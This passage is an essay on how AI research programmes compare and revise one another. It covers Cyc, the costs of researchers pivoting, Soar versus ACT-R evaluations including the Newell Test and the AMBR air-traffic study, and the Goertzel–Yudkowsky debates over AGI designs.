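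Secrecy explains only part of this neglect. Cycorp released a free version, OpenCyc, which by 2012 contained 239,000 concepts and about two million facts, most of which classified one thing as a kind of another. Researchers could also license a larger version. Yet Davis found that they used almost any other resource instead, such as Wikipedia or WordNet, a database of English words. He said that the AI community regarded Cyc as "a very elaborate failure", and that even specialists in knowledge representation often agreed. He did not claim to know whether they were right, but he worried that researchers might be ignoring a useful resource without having looked at it.

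### The last paper and the present company

Cycorp survived on contracts. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a new company, Lucid, that was selling applications of Cyc. It had worked with the Cleveland Clinic on a system that lets doctors search for patients suitable for clinical studies and explains why it selected each one. Davis reasoned that the customers must have been fairly satisfied, since they had paid the bills for thirty years, but that this meant little unless one knew how they used the system.

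By 2023 the most successful AI systems were large language models, which had learned from text without the foundation of common sense that Lenat had thought necessary. They could usually work out who "they" referred to in his sentence about the police. Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), a few weeks before Lenat's death. They argued that language models produce plausible statements that may not be true, whereas Cyc can show every step of its reasoning and the source of each piece of knowledge. They set out sixteen requirements for trustworthy AI and proposed combining the two approaches.

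This was a real but limited change in Lenat's position. In 1984 he had justified Cyc by the lack of any alternative, and in 2023 by the faults of an alternative that worked. Marcus, who had earlier written about common sense with Davis, is a rare example of an outsider who studied Cyc and joined its founder in arguing for combining it with language models. Their paper was a proposal, so it could not show that the combination would perform better than a language model alone.

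Cycorp's undated *Frequently Asked Questions* is written for business clients and puts the knowledge base at about 25 million assertions. Wang still lists Cyc among the active AGI projects, but the two publications he recommends are Lenat's 1995 article and the 1990 book, so readers who follow his guide will learn about Cyc as it was more than thirty years ago.

### When it makes sense to stay

A sunk investment is time, money, skill or reputation that someone has already put into a direction and would lose by abandoning it. The sunk-cost fallacy is treating the loss itself as a reason to continue. The $50 million spent on Cyc by 2001 was gone whatever Lenat did next, so it should not have influenced his decision.

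Skill is different, because it affects what a researcher can do in future and is usually worth most in the field where they acquired it. Suppose a researcher produces two useful results a year in her present field. Experienced people in a rival field produce 2.4, but she would need two years to learn it. Over the next five years she would get 10 results by staying and 7.2 by moving; over fifteen years she would get 30 and 31.2. She should move only if she has more than twelve years left to work, however long she has already spent in her present field. If people in the rival field produced four results a year, the break-even point would fall to four years.

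Lenat had sound reasons of this kind to stay. By 2001 he had a large knowledge base, staff trained to extend it and paying customers, all of which would have been worth much less in another programme. But the case for moving grew stronger over time. In 1995 he had very high hopes that Cyc would support language understanding and machine learning within ten years. In 2002 he still hoped that conversations with the public would start the process. Repeated delays should have lowered his estimate of *p*, but outsiders cannot tell whether he ignored them or still judged Cyc the best use of what he had built.

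### Measuring the pivot penalty

*The pivot penalty in research*, by the economists Hill and colleagues (2025), measures how much researchers lose by changing direction, across science as a whole. It covers about 26 million papers published between 1970 and 2020, as well as US patents. Hill and colleagues compared the mix of journals each paper cited with the mix in the same author's recent work, and scored the difference from 0 for no change to 1 for no overlap. They then checked whether the paper was among the 5% most cited in its field and year.

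Papers with the smallest pivots reached the top 5% about 7.4% of the time, and those with the largest only about 2.2% of the time. The gap has grown over five decades and appears in nearly every field. It could exist because weaker researchers change subjects more often, so Hill and colleagues also looked at events that pushed or pulled people into new subjects, such as the retraction of a paper they had relied on and the COVID-19 pandemic. Papers with larger pivots had lower impact in these cases too.

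Applying these percentages to AGI teams would be a mistake. A researcher who moved from Cyc to Soar might keep citing the same AI journals, and would then score close to zero despite having to learn a new theory and abandon years of software. Citations also depend on reputation, so part of the penalty may arise because readers in the new field do not know the newcomer. Hill and colleagues also measured what researchers lose by moving to another subject, which is much more than they would lose by studying it. The two are connected, though, because the more a team would lose by moving, the lower *V*, the value to the team of finding out that a rival's approach is better.

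Kyle Myers estimated how much funding it takes to get scientists to change topics. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), he used data from the US National Institutes of Health, which sometimes offers grants for research on topics it has chosen. Myers compared each topic with scientists' previous work and examined who applied. Because scientists prefer both larger grants and familiar topics, he could infer from their applications how much extra money makes up for a less familiar topic. He found that even a small change of topic requires a substantial amount of funding. The targeted grants also attracted more productive scientists, which may more than offset the extra cost.

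Myers studied biomedical researchers, who could decline an offer and carry on with their usual work. A large AI laboratory can assign its employees to a new project or hire people who already have the skills, so the cost of redirecting a university scientist is a poor guide to the laboratory's cost of changing direction. It is a better guide for a small academic group that depends on grants, as many AGI projects do.

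### Change through newcomers

A field can change when new people enter it, even if established researchers rarely move. The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested a version of this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* They identified 12,935 eminent life scientists, 452 of whom died while still active in research, and compared the small fields where those 452 had worked with similar fields whose leading scientists had lived.

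After an eminent scientist died, the number of papers by former collaborators fell by about a fifth relative to the comparison fields, while papers by people who had never collaborated with the scientist rose by about 8.6%. The newcomers drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. Few of the eminent scientists had been in a position to block rivals' grants or papers, so outsiders had apparently stayed away mostly by choice.

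These results do not show that anybody changed their mind, since the increase came from people who had not worked with the dead scientist. They also concern fields that anyone could enter by reading the literature and publishing a paper. By contrast, Cycorp owns the full Cyc knowledge base and OpenCyc has closed, so an outsider who wanted to take the work in a new direction after Lenat's death would first need the company's permission.

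## Soar, ACT-R and the comparison of cognitive architectures

Nobody seems to have carried out the evaluation Davis planned for Cyc, but cognitive architecture researchers have examined one another's work much more closely. Since the 1990s they have rebuilt a rival's system, graded theories against a common list of criteria, run competing models on the same task, and tried to write down what they agree on. Most of this work concerned Soar and ACT-R.

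### Newell's case for unified theories

Allen Newell, a founder of symbolic AI, was often frustrated with cognitive science. Psychologists had many reliable experimental results but a separate small theory for almost every one, and he thought they had lost sight of the whole mind. One of his examples was short-term memory, where researchers had fitted their theories to laboratory experiments without asking whether a person with such a memory could function intelligently. A theory might correctly predict which items on a list people forget, and still imply that nobody could follow a page of text.

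In his 1990 book *Unified Theories of Cognition*, Newell proposed explaining perception, thought and action with a single set of mechanisms. Such a theory is harder to protect from results that don't fit it, because a researcher who adjusts its account of memory to suit one experiment also changes its predictions for all the others. He presented Soar, which he had developed with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom, as an example of what such a theory could look like.

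ACT-R descends from a theory that the psychologist John Anderson published in 1976. According to *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022), the two architectures are similar in structure, but ACT-R's developers mainly wanted to model human behaviour, while Soar's mainly wanted to build general AI agents. Researchers have used each architecture for both purposes. A comparison based on human data therefore tests ACT-R's main purpose but only a secondary use of Soar.

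### Adding 2 and 3

Both architectures use production rules, which have the form "if these conditions hold, do this". Suppose each has to add 2 and 3.

Soar treats the task of adding 2 and 3 as a problem space, a set of possible states and of operators that change one state into another. The starting state contains the question "2 + 3 = ?". If Soar has a rule that supplies the answer, it applies it. Otherwise, it reaches an impasse and sets up a subgoal to resolve it. Within the subgoal, other rules might count up two steps from 3, to 4 and then 5, and return 5 to the original problem. Soar then stores a new rule that the answer to 2 + 3 is 5, so it will not need to count the next time. This is called chunking. TECFA's *Soar (A. Newell et al.)* lists some of the psychological claims that follow from this design, including that all learning comes from pursuing goals and that it happens at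 the rate at which impasses occur, on average one new chunk every two seconds.

ACT-R stores facts separately from rules, in a declarative memory. To add 2 and 3, one rule reads the problem and requests a matching addition fact. The memory returns "2 + 3 = 5", and a second rule gives the answer. ACT-R calls the fact a chunk, but in Soar a chunk is a newly learned rule, so a reader moving between the two literatures can easily misunderstand both.

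Whether ACT-R retrieves the right fact depends on each fact's activation. Activation rises with recent and frequent use, with links to whatever the system is attending to, and with how well the fact matches the request. It also varies randomly. If *A*₁ is the activation of "2 + 3 = 5", *A*₂ is that of the similar fact "2 + 4 = 6", and *s* sets the amount of random variation, the probability of retrieving the right one is

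*P* = e^(*A*₁/*s*) / (e^(*A*₁/*s*) + e^(*A*₂/*s*)).

With the invented values *A*₁ = 1, *A*₂ = 0 and *s* = 0.5, the probability is 88%, and ACT-R produces the answer 6 the other 12% of the time. If practice raises *A*₁ to 2, the probability rises to 98%. Activation also determines how long the retrieval takes, so the same values yield predictions about both errors and speed.

With practice, ACT-R can also combine the two rules into one that answers 5 without retrieving anything from memory. Both architectures then contain a rule that goes straight from the problem to the answer, so a psychologist who watched only a practised adult say "five" could not tell which theory was right. To distinguish the theories, the psychologist would need evidence from earlier in learning, when performance is slower and less accurate.

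### Rebuilding Soar

Newell's argument was already well known when Richard Cooper and Tim Shallice, two psychologists outside the Soar group, examined it in *Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition* (1995). They said that nobody had yet assessed the methodological problems of unified theories in concrete terms. In their view, Newell had not adequately dealt with the difficulties that the grand psychological theories of the 1930s faced, or with irrelevant specification, which affects any theory written as a program.

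A programmer has to specify every detail of a program before it will run, including many that the theory doesn't cover. In the addition example, the programmer has to decide how long working memory keeps the number that Soar has reached. If Soar then makes human-like mistakes, they might come from that decision rather than from Newell's theory of impasses, in which case they would not be evidence for the theory.

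Cooper and Shallice called Soar an impressive body of research but concluded that it was "ill specified" as a computational and psychological theory and did not stand up to close empirical testing. Soar's code fully specified the program, but it did not distinguish the parts Newell would have to defend as psychology from the parts he could change freely.

The following year, in *A systematic methodology for cognitive modelling*, Cooper, Fox and colleagues (1996) tried to separate the two. They rewrote Soar in Sceptic, a language they had designed so that the specification of a theory could run as a program. The rewritten system, Sceptic Soar, was simple enough for a reader to see the essentials of the theory and for a researcher to try different assumptions. They demonstrated this with three computational experiments in which they modified Soar's working memory.

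The addition task shows how such an experiment works. Suppose one version of Soar keeps every item until the subgoal ends, and another deletes each item after a fixed time. If both count correctly and learn the same rule, the length of storage is only a programming detail for this task. If the second version loses its place while counting, the original's success depended on an assumption about memory, and its developers need psychological evidence for that assumption. Running only the original program would not distinguish these cases, because it gives the correct answer in both. Cooper and colleagues could run experiments like this because they had built their own copy.

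Since the criticism, Soar's developers have added long-term declarative memories alongside its rules. This makes Soar more like ACT-R, but it does not mean the critics persuaded them. Cooper returned to the subject in *Cognitive Architectures as Lakatosian Research Programs* (2006), which applies Lakatos's account of research programmes to two cases.

### The Newell Test

Newell listed thirteen criteria that a theory of the human mind should meet, first in 1980 and again in 1990. Anderson and his colleague Christian Lebiere reduced them to twelve and applied them in a 2003 article, *The Newell Test for a theory of cognition*. At first they gave letter grades only to ACT-R, but during peer review they were persuaded to add classical connectionism, meaning neural networks that learn by methods such as back-propagation.

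Anderson and Lebiere ranked each theory's performance on a criterion against its performance on the others, because they decided that it made no sense to grade their own theory against somebody else's. Each theory had to receive one "best", four "better", two "mixed", four "worse" and one "worst".

| Criterion | What the theory should explain | Connectionism | ACT-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible behaviour | How people can learn almost any task | Mixed | Better |
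| Real-time performance | How people respond as fast as they do | Worse | Best |
| Adaptive behaviour | How thinking serves people's needs | Better | Better |
| Vast knowledge base | How people use very large amounts of knowledge | Worse | Mixed |
| Dynamic behaviour | How people cope with unexpected changes | Mixed | Better |
| Knowledge integration | How people combine ideas, as in analogy | Worse | Mixed |
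| Natural language | How people understand and use language | Better | Worse |
| Consciousness | What self-awareness does | Worse | Worse |
| Learning | How people learn in many different ways | Better | Better |
| Development | How abilities grow during childhood | Better | Worse |
| Evolution | How the human mind arose | Worst | Worst |
| Brain | How the brain carries out each process | Best | Worse |

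ACT-R did best on real-time performance because every step in an ACT-R model comes with a duration. For instance, the system needs at least a tenth of a second to press a button in response to something it sees. Connectionists often converted their networks' processing cycles into seconds arbitrarily. But they had a well-developed account of language, while ACT-R's models of it were fragmentary. ACT-R's developers had also never tested it with anything close to the amount of knowledge a person has.

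Both theories had to receive the same set of grades, so the table cannot show which is better overall, and a "better" in one column may represent less success than a "mixed" in the other. Wayne Gray, Michael Schoelles and Christopher Myers, who used ACT-R to study how people interact with equipment, overlooked this in their commentary. They picked the six criteria that mattered most to their work, counted the grades in each column, and took the result as support for choosing ACT-R over connectionism.

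Anderson and Lebiere's explanations for the grades were less neutral than the grading scheme. They attributed connectionism's weaknesses to its refusal to recognise a symbolic level of thought, but most of ACT-R's to work that nobody had yet done. James McClelland and David Plaut, leading connectionists in the same department as Anderson, had discussed the article with him and Lebiere but refused any role that might imply a position on it. They then wrote a critical commentary with two colleagues. They said they accepted a symbolic level as an approximation to what networks of simple units do, and denied only that the basic principles of thinking belong at that level.

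McClelland and his colleagues' most useful objection concerned the English past tense. An ACT-R model by Niels Taatgen and Anderson produces a past tense either with the general "-ed" rule or with something specific to that verb, and only one rule can act at a time. An irregular verb therefore gains nothing from resembling the regular ones, yet 59% of irregular past-tense verbs end in the sound "d" or "t", as regular ones do. In a neural network, the connections that add the "t" sound to "like" to make "liked" also help to turn "keep" into "kept". McClelland and his colleagues expected ACT-R's developers to solve the problem by letting several rules act together, which would make ACT-R more like a neural network. They identified a particular mechanism and the evidence against it, which gave ACT-R's developers more to work with than a grade would.

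Other commentators thought that Anderson and Lebiere had chosen the wrong theory for comparison. Stephen Grossberg complained of a "straw man" and said his own neural theory of cognition met the criteria at least as well as the networks in the article. Claire O'Loughlin and Annette Karmiloff-Smith argued that connectionism was a set of tools for modelling quite different theories, so there was no single theory to grade.

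Several critics objected to Anderson and Lebiere's criteria themselves. Petros Gelepithis pointed out that they had dropped Newell's 1990 requirement that a mind operate within a social community. Sylvain Sirois thought the criterion of knowledge integration favoured the symbolic tradition. David Spurrett wanted to add embodiment, since people use their bodies and surroundings to help them think.

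The most damaging criticism came from Taatgen (2003), who had worked on ACT-R. *Poppering the Newell Test* argues that the test rewards a theory for covering many subjects when it should penalise false predictions. A programming language could in principle cover all twelve criteria while predicting nothing about people. Anderson and Lebiere had partly answered this by listing things ACT-R cannot do, such as adding and multiplying at the same time as fast as it can do either alone. They counted this limit as a success because people do not seem able to do it either. But none of the twelve grades measures how many such predictions have failed.

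They meant the grades mainly as a guide to what each theory's developers should work on next, and ACT-R's history suggests that this can work. Earlier versions largely ignored perception and action. Members of the ACT-R community who wanted to model timing and changing environments borrowed most of the missing parts from EPIC, an architecture by David Meyer and David Kieras. ACT-R's developers then had to redesign their own goal and memory components to match, which changed the architecture fundamentally. This is one of the few clear cases of a team adopting a rival's design, and it happened because the team needed something the rival had already built.

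### Air traffic control as a common test

In 1992 Steven Vere suggested a "Cognitive Decathlon", in which architectures would compete across many events without having to beat a specialist system at any of them. The US Air Force later paid for a smaller comparison because it wanted more realistic simulated people for military exercises and no existing architecture was fully satisfactory. An earlier National Academies review had described the purpose, assumptions and operation of eleven architectures, including Soar and ACT-R, but had not set them a common task.

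The Agent-based Modeling and Behavior Representation (AMBR) project compared different cognitive architectures on the same tasks. Most of the money came from the Air Force Research Laboratory, according to the project's 2005 book, *Modeling Human Behavior With Integrated Cognitive Architectures*. Kevin Gluck of the laboratory and Richard Pew of BBN Technologies, a research company, edited the book. *The AMBR Model Comparison Project*, by Gluck and Pew, describes the procedure. A team from BBN moderated each round. The organisers chose a difficult kind of behaviour and collected data from people performing a task that required it. Modellers using different architectures then built models of the task, and the project compared their results with the human data.

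The first round tested multitasking. People and models performed a simplified version of the work of an air traffic controller who handles aircraft between airports. The four entries used ACT-R, COGNET/iGEN, D-COG, and EPIC-Soar, which combined Soar with EPIC. An Air Force Research Laboratory report (2002) describes the Soar model, which the company Soar Technology built. The third round tested category learning, in which people work out from examples which things belong together. The whole project took several years, much longer than the afternoon Pratt spent with Cyc.

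Several models matched the human results about equally well, so the comparison could not settle which architecture was right. One reason is that different mechanisms can produce identical results. Suppose a controller has to deal with four aircraft, each needing one second of full attention. If the controller handles them one at a time, they are finished after 1, 2, 3 and 4 seconds. If the controller divides attention equally among them, all four are finished after 4 seconds. The total time is the same, as it would be for any number of aircraft. A study that measured only total time could not distinguish the two explanations, however many people took part. It would have to record when the controller finished with the first aircraft. The difference matters here because ACT-R can apply only one rule at a time, while EPIC has no such limit.

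A second reason is that each model contained more than its architecture. The team also had to supply knowledge of air traffic control, choose a strategy, and set numerical values such as the amount of random variation in memory. A skilled team with a poor architecture might do as well as a less skilled team with a good one. To separate the effect of the architecture from the skill of the team, the organisers would have needed several teams to build models independently in each architecture, which would have multiplied the cost.

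Researchers also disagreed more broadly about how much a good fit to data shows. The psychologists Seth Roberts and Hal Pashler had argued in 2000 that it is weak evidence because it is so easy to obtain. Anderson and Lebiere replied that ACT-R was becoming able to predict results in advance, and that their undergraduates were building models that predicted response times without adjusting any values to fit the data. In *A Theory-Based Model of Cognitive Workload and Its Applications*, Lebiere says that his ACT-R model of a synthetic air traffic control task agreed with a wide range of behavioural measures. Agreement on many measures is better evidence than agreement on total time alone, because fewer wrong mechanisms can produce it, but it does not rule out a rival that agrees with the same measures.

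### From a standard model to a common one

In 2017 three veterans of these projects tried to find out how much they already agreed on. Laird was still developing Soar, and Lebiere had worked on ACT-R since 1991. Rosenbloom had left Soar and later developed another architecture, Sigma, according to the podcast Brain Inspired. In *A Standard Model of the Mind*, Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom (2017) combined ideas from all three architectures with an initial consensus from a 2013 symposium. They named their model after the standard model of particle physics and said it was not itself an architecture. AGI researchers had already attempted a joint roadmap of their own.

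*Towards a Predictive Processing Implementation of the Common Model of Cognition* (2021) summarises the parts the three agreed on. Perceptual and motor modules connect the mind to its surroundings, working memory holds the information in use, declarative memory holds knowledge of the world, and procedural memory controls the flow of information and evaluates possible actions. In the addition example, perception supplies the digits, working memory holds the problem, declarative memory supplies 5, and procedural memory selects each step. Supporters of Soar and ACT-R can accept this description and still disagree about how the system learns from the experience.

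The model left out many subjects, including emotion and metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking). According to the organisers' page for a follow-up meeting, the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *2017 Symposium*, an omission often marks a subject on which researchers still need to reach consensus, and does not mean that the subject is unimportant. Leaving such subjects out made agreement easier, but it also excluded the questions on which the architectures differed most.

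Some respondents thought even this much agreement was premature. In *Towards a Comprehensive Standard Model of Human-like Minds* (2017), Thomas Hinrichs and Kenneth Forbus warned that an overly precise model could marginalize promising approaches. They also found the comparison with physics weak. Physicists can use laws of symmetry to predict new particles, but cognitive scientists have no similar laws for determining which parts a mind must have or how finely to divide it.

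Bello and Bringsjord, in *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind*, reported a "glaring omission" and questioned the standard of evidence for saying that the architectures had converged. The second point is hard to dismiss because Sigma was not developed independently of Soar and ACT-R. Rosenbloom helped to create both Soar and Sigma, and *Representational Issues in the Debate on the Standard Model of the Mind* (2018) says that Sigma starts from Soar's basic assumptions and blends lessons from Soar and ACT-R. The agreement among the three is therefore much weaker evidence for their shared design than it would be if three teams had arrived at it separately.

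The "Standard Model of the Mind" was soon renamed the "Common Model of Cognition", and the second name has lasted. Rosenbloom (2019), in *Curriculum Vitae*, lists a 2017 symposium under the first name and a 2018 one under the second. Stocco, Sibert and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of the human connectome data*, tested the model against brain scans and reported support for it. *Towards a Predictive Processing Implementation of the Common Model of Cognition* describes the evidence as scans of 200 people performing seven tasks. Activity in different brain areas was correlated in ways that fitted the model's modules and their connections. Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom were among the study's authors, so it was not an independent evaluation. It also could not help anyone choose between Soar and ACT-R, because the common model describes both.

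The most practical benefit so far is that work on one architecture can be useful to the others. *Analogical Concept Memory for Architectures Implementing the Common Model of Cognition* (2022) describes a new kind of memory for Soar that stores concepts and learns them by analogy. Its designers expected their findings to carry over to ACT-R and Sigma because the three organise information in similar ways. This remains an expectation until somebody builds the memory into another architecture.

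The common model has not led the projects to merge. *A Novel Skill Modeling Approach* (2025) introduces Soar and ACT-R one after the other in a section called "Toward a standard model". *Toward an Integrated Cognitive–Ergonomic Architecture for Human–Machine Interaction* (2026) considers architectures for modelling skills such as welding, and it also treats Soar and ACT-R as separate options, alongside a third, LIDA.

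## AGI designers reading one another's designs, 2002–2012

Soar and ACT-R researchers could compare running programs with data from human subjects. Outside their community, several people in the early 2000s were designing complete AGI systems on very little money. They had mostly documents to show each other, and they argued about these on public mailing lists. The archives preserve their objections and show how long it took two designers to understand each other.

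### Novamente, DGI and NARS

Ben Goertzel's design was Novamente, the predecessor of OpenCog. It stores knowledge as a network of nodes and links, and can treat any group of them as a single node, so a complicated idea has the same form as a simple one. It learns mainly by two methods. Probabilistic term logic (PTL) draws uncertain conclusions from uncertain premises. The Bayesian optimisation algorithm (BOA) tries many small programs on a task, estimates which parts tend to occur together in the best ones, and generates new programs from that estimate. An agent in a simulated world might use BOA to learn how to pick up a ball, and PTL to infer that the same movements may work for an orange. In a talk, Goertzel (2007) said that Novamente differed from other approaches in its focus on how a self, free will and reflective awareness could emerge from such lower-level processes.

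Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, described his design, which he called deliberative general intelligence (DGI), in a long paper, "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence". Its lowest level is program code. The next level is modalities, such as vision, which find features in raw data and hold mental images. Concepts generalise over those images, thoughts combine concepts, and deliberation is a sequence of thoughts directed at a goal. For example, someone wondering whether a sofa will fit through a door pictures the sofa, thinks "it might fit on its side", turns the picture round and looks again. Novamente could answer the same question from statements about widths and heights, without any picture.

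Pei Wang's NARS (Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System) is also a reasoning system, but each of its beliefs has two numbers that record how the evidence stands. If *w* is the amount of evidence about a statement and *w*⁺ is the part that supports it, then

frequency = *w*⁺ / *w* and confidence = *w* / (*w* + *k*),

where *k* is a constant, usually 1. Suppose NARS has met four ravens, all of them black. "Ravens are black" then has a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 4/5, or 0.8. If a separate source reports five more ravens, four of them black, the frequency falls to 8/9, or 0.89, while the confidence rises to 0.9. Confidence never reaches 1, so new evidence can always change a belief. NARS also has to divide limited time among its tasks, and it may give a quick answer and improve it later.

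Wang had worked with Goertzel at Webmind, an earlier AI company. Even so, Goertzel later used probability theory in Novamente, and Wang rejected it as a foundation for NARS.

### "Percept" and "pattern"

Goertzel had a practical reason to read Yudkowsky's paper closely, because he was editing the book it was meant for, which had the working title *Real AI*. They discussed the paper in a thread called *DGI Paper* on SL4, a mailing list about the far future of technology. At least four long messages, sent between 13 April and 4 May 2002, were largely about what a few words meant.

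Goertzel began by asking what Yudkowsky meant by "percept" and "perception", terms that Goertzel himself used for the processing of signals from the outside world. Yudkowsky replied that the senses were only a special case of perception. In his theory, people also perceive abstract objects and their own thoughts, and he called all of this "imagery". He cited rats that had learned to press one lever after two flashes or two sounds, and another after four flashes or four sounds. When the rats got two flashes and two sounds together, they pressed the lever for four. Yudkowsky inferred that they had an image of quantity that drew on both sight and hearing but was specific to neither.

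Goertzel answered less than four hours later that he still did not know what "imagery" meant. He thought abstract reasoning could sometimes do without it, and that many of his own concepts came from combining older ones. He thought the confusion arose partly because Yudkowsky was using words in slightly unusual ways without defining them, and partly because the two men had different intuitions, based on introspection and their reading in cognitive science. He said he could not judge how deeply their intuitions differed until they had cleared up the wording. He considered this normal in the field and one reason progress was so slow. At Webmind, he and Wang had often needed a long time to reach a common language. Once they had one, about 75% of their differences disappeared, and they attributed the other 25% to intuition.

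The next day the argument moved on to the meaning of "pattern". In *Patterns and intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) first restated Goertzel's definition. The complexity of a string of digits *X*, written *c*(*X*), is the size of the smallest Turing machine (an idealised computer) that produces it. *Y* is a pattern in *X* if *Y* is similar to *X* and *c*(*Y*) is less than *c*(*X*). For Yudkowsky, *Y* was a pattern in *X* if it gave a useful approximation of *X* and took less computation to produce. Goertzel's definition is therefore based on the length of a description, whereas Yudkowsky's is based on the computation needed to produce it, and the two can conflict. For example, a program that opens a safe by trying every combination is very short but may run for years.

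Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with the chess matches between Garry Kasparov and IBM's Deep Blue. He assumed that Kasparov considered 1.8 moves a second and Deep Blue two billion, and that they played about equally well. By Goertzel's definition, Deep Blue had the stronger patterns because its method was far simpler. By Yudkowsky's definition Kasparov did, since he needed about a billionth of the search. (The usual figure for Deep Blue is nearer 200 million positions a second, which weakens the comparison by a factor of ten and leaves the argument intact.)

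The definitions helped explain why Goertzel credited evolution, and some methods based on neural networks, with a kind of general intelligence, while Yudkowsky called them merely "generic". But Goertzel had already said that such methods use too many resources, so the two agreed on this point and disagreed mostly about the word. Yudkowsky also made a substantive claim, that neural networks can be applied to any problem but do not make it much more tractable. This claim has held up poorly, because very large networks now help with a wide range of problems, which is what his own definition of general intelligence requires.

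### What was left after three weeks

On 4 May, Yudkowsky wrote that he had not understood Goertzel's complaint about "perception" at all until he read "Perceptual Symbol Systems" by the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou. He now thought that he and Goertzel came from different "civilizations". Computer scientists traditionally separate perception from cognition, whereas in the brain sciences "perception" covers much more, and nobody assumes that the two use different representations. He said that Novamente's logic looked daringly loose to a logician, but that to a psychologist it covered only a small, stereotypically logical part of human reasoning.

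Yudkowsky had also found that he could make sense of Goertzel's other remarks by imagining how Novamente would represent them. In April, he had claimed that people think one thought at a time, even when they alternate between finishing a paper and wanting ice cream. Goertzel had replied that in his own mind such thoughts occurred at the same time. This baffled Yudkowsky until he remembered that Novamente activates many structures at once. He then restated his claim, saying that many mental events happen together but a person can pronounce only one inner sentence at a time.

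| Subject | Goertzel | Yudkowsky | After 4 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Perception" | Handling signals from outside | Also includes abstract imagery and awareness of one's thoughts | Yudkowsky had traced the difference to two fields |
| "Concept" | Any idea, named or not | A reusable unit, distinct from a thought | Yudkowsky had traced it to the two designs |
| Abstract thought | Imagery is one method among several | Imagery is the basis | Disputed |
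| New concepts | Some come from mixing the internal parts of old ones | Human concepts do not form this way | Disputed |
| Learning from online data | Financial and biological databases are good places to start | Each is a separate environment that needs its own built-in machinery | Disputed |

Yudkowsky thought that only 25%, or perhaps 15%, of his differences with Goertzel could be removed, whereas Goertzel hoped that most would go away. Yudkowsky said that Novamente felt alien to him because, in his opinion, Goertzel was "doing everything wrong". He added that he did not envy Goertzel the job of checking this opinion, since Goertzel would have to model how Yudkowsky understood Novamente through DGI.

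Yudkowsky and Goertzel were both well informed, but after three weeks they had only partly translated their designs into each other's terms. Yudkowsky had agreed to clarify a few terms in his paper if he found the time, but neither man changed his design. Their most specific dispute was about learning from the internet. Yudkowsky compared an AI that tried to learn from web pages to a person learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, and Goertzel wanted the AI to master non-linguistic data before it moved on to related text. Large language models have since learned mainly from text, without the preparation either man had in mind. More discussion in 2002 would probably not have settled the dispute, because this evidence did not yet exist.

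### Objections from Novamente's readers

By December 2004 Goertzel's draft description of Novamente had grown to 29 chapters, which he planned to publish as three books. He posted part of its conclusion to SL4 in *Artificial General Intelligence Research - Help Wanted* (Goertzel, 2004). Most early readers were surprised, and at least mildly impressed, that anyone had worked out a design in such detail, but many doubted his conjecture that the finished system would reach human-level intelligence. Goertzel was only really interested in complaints from people who believed that some AGI design was possible, and he answered four of these complaints.

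| Objection | Goertzel's answer |
|---|---|
| The design has too many parts to coordinate. | He wished it were simpler, but every simpler design he knew seemed unworkable. The brain is complicated too. |
| BOA and PTL are not enough, and the system needs a more powerful learning algorithm. | Critics never named the algorithm. The two methods would probably suffice if, after closer integration, BOA could learn programs of 500 to 1,000 nodes. |
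| The designers build in too much, when the system should organise itself. | The brain seems to have a lot built in, and pure self-organisation would need too much time, memory and computing power. |
| Logic should emerge from simpler processes instead of being programmed. | PTL also works below the level of symbols, where it differs little mathematically from a standard account of learning in nerve cells. |

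The second answer is the most useful because it includes a result that could count against the design. If BOA still failed on programs of that size after the team had integrated it with PTL, Goertzel would have had to look for another algorithm. His complaint about the critics is weaker because someone can show that a method is inadequate without having a replacement, as Minsky and Papert did with the simple perceptron. The first and third answers amount to little more than the claim that alternatives would be worse, which is a reason to pursue Novamente but not to expect it to work.

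These are also Goertzel's own summaries of what his critics said. He was raising money at the time, and the accompanying appeal, from a non-profit connected with the project, sought $80,000 to have Novamente control an agent in a simulated world by the end of 2005. He described the design as the only likely-looking solution he knew of that anyone had proposed in detail. But he also reported that the answers seldom fully satisfied his critics, and that many still considered him overconfident.

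A year later, Goertzel (2005) was gloomier about his readers. He wrote on the blog page *A General Theory of the Development of Forms* that nobody else, including the other members of his team, had appreciated most of the subtlety in Novamente, though many of his teammates understood a lot. At Biomind, his bioinformatics company, he said everyone on the technical team fully understood the methods. Some possible investors had just decided against Novamente, and he thought its complexity was one reason. He may have been right, but his teammates' limited understanding should have worried him more, because if people who worked on the design every day could not see most of its merits, an outside evaluator had little chance of doing so.

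The Novamente group's own assessments of other projects were short. In the 2007 survey *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Cassio Pennachin and Goertzel called Soar a "disembodied problem-solving tool". They wrote that many people thought ACT-R lacked adequate mechanisms for large-scale creative thinking. A survey has to be brief, but readers of this one could have dismissed ACT-R for reasons no better than the ones Goertzel disliked when people dismissed Novamente.

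### Who is entitled to judge a design?

In November 2007 the economist Robin Hanson, who had spent ten years as an AI researcher, asked two mailing lists for the best evidence that AI would progress quickly. He was preparing an article for *IEEE Spectrum* and wanted arguments that should convince a wide academic audience. He started from his own estimate of when whole brain emulation would be possible, and looked for reasons to think that a programmed AGI would come sooner.

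Ed Porter, who was working on ideas for a similar system, almost certainly wrote one reply telling the sceptics that their doubts did not reflect badly on their intelligence or their knowledge of AI. He said that even bright people could not be expected to understand the promise of a Novamente-like approach unless they had spent a lot of time thinking about it. These words appear under Mark Waser's name in a later message, but Waser, another member of the list, had quoted them to disagree. Goertzel's follow-up begins with "Ed" and points out to him that Waser had in fact read some of the documents.

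Waser had read the detailed design under a non-disclosure agreement about three years earlier, and had looked at some of the source code. He believed that an AGI could be built on Novamente, but expected a shorter and easier path to overtake it. He gave three reasons:

- Novamente was very good at discovering patterns in large amounts of data, but other parts of the design had large gaps where the hard work remained to be done.
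- He had come to doubt that discovery was the kind of learning an AGI needs. Novamente could not yet reason by analogy, for example, and he was not convinced by Goertzel's plans for this.
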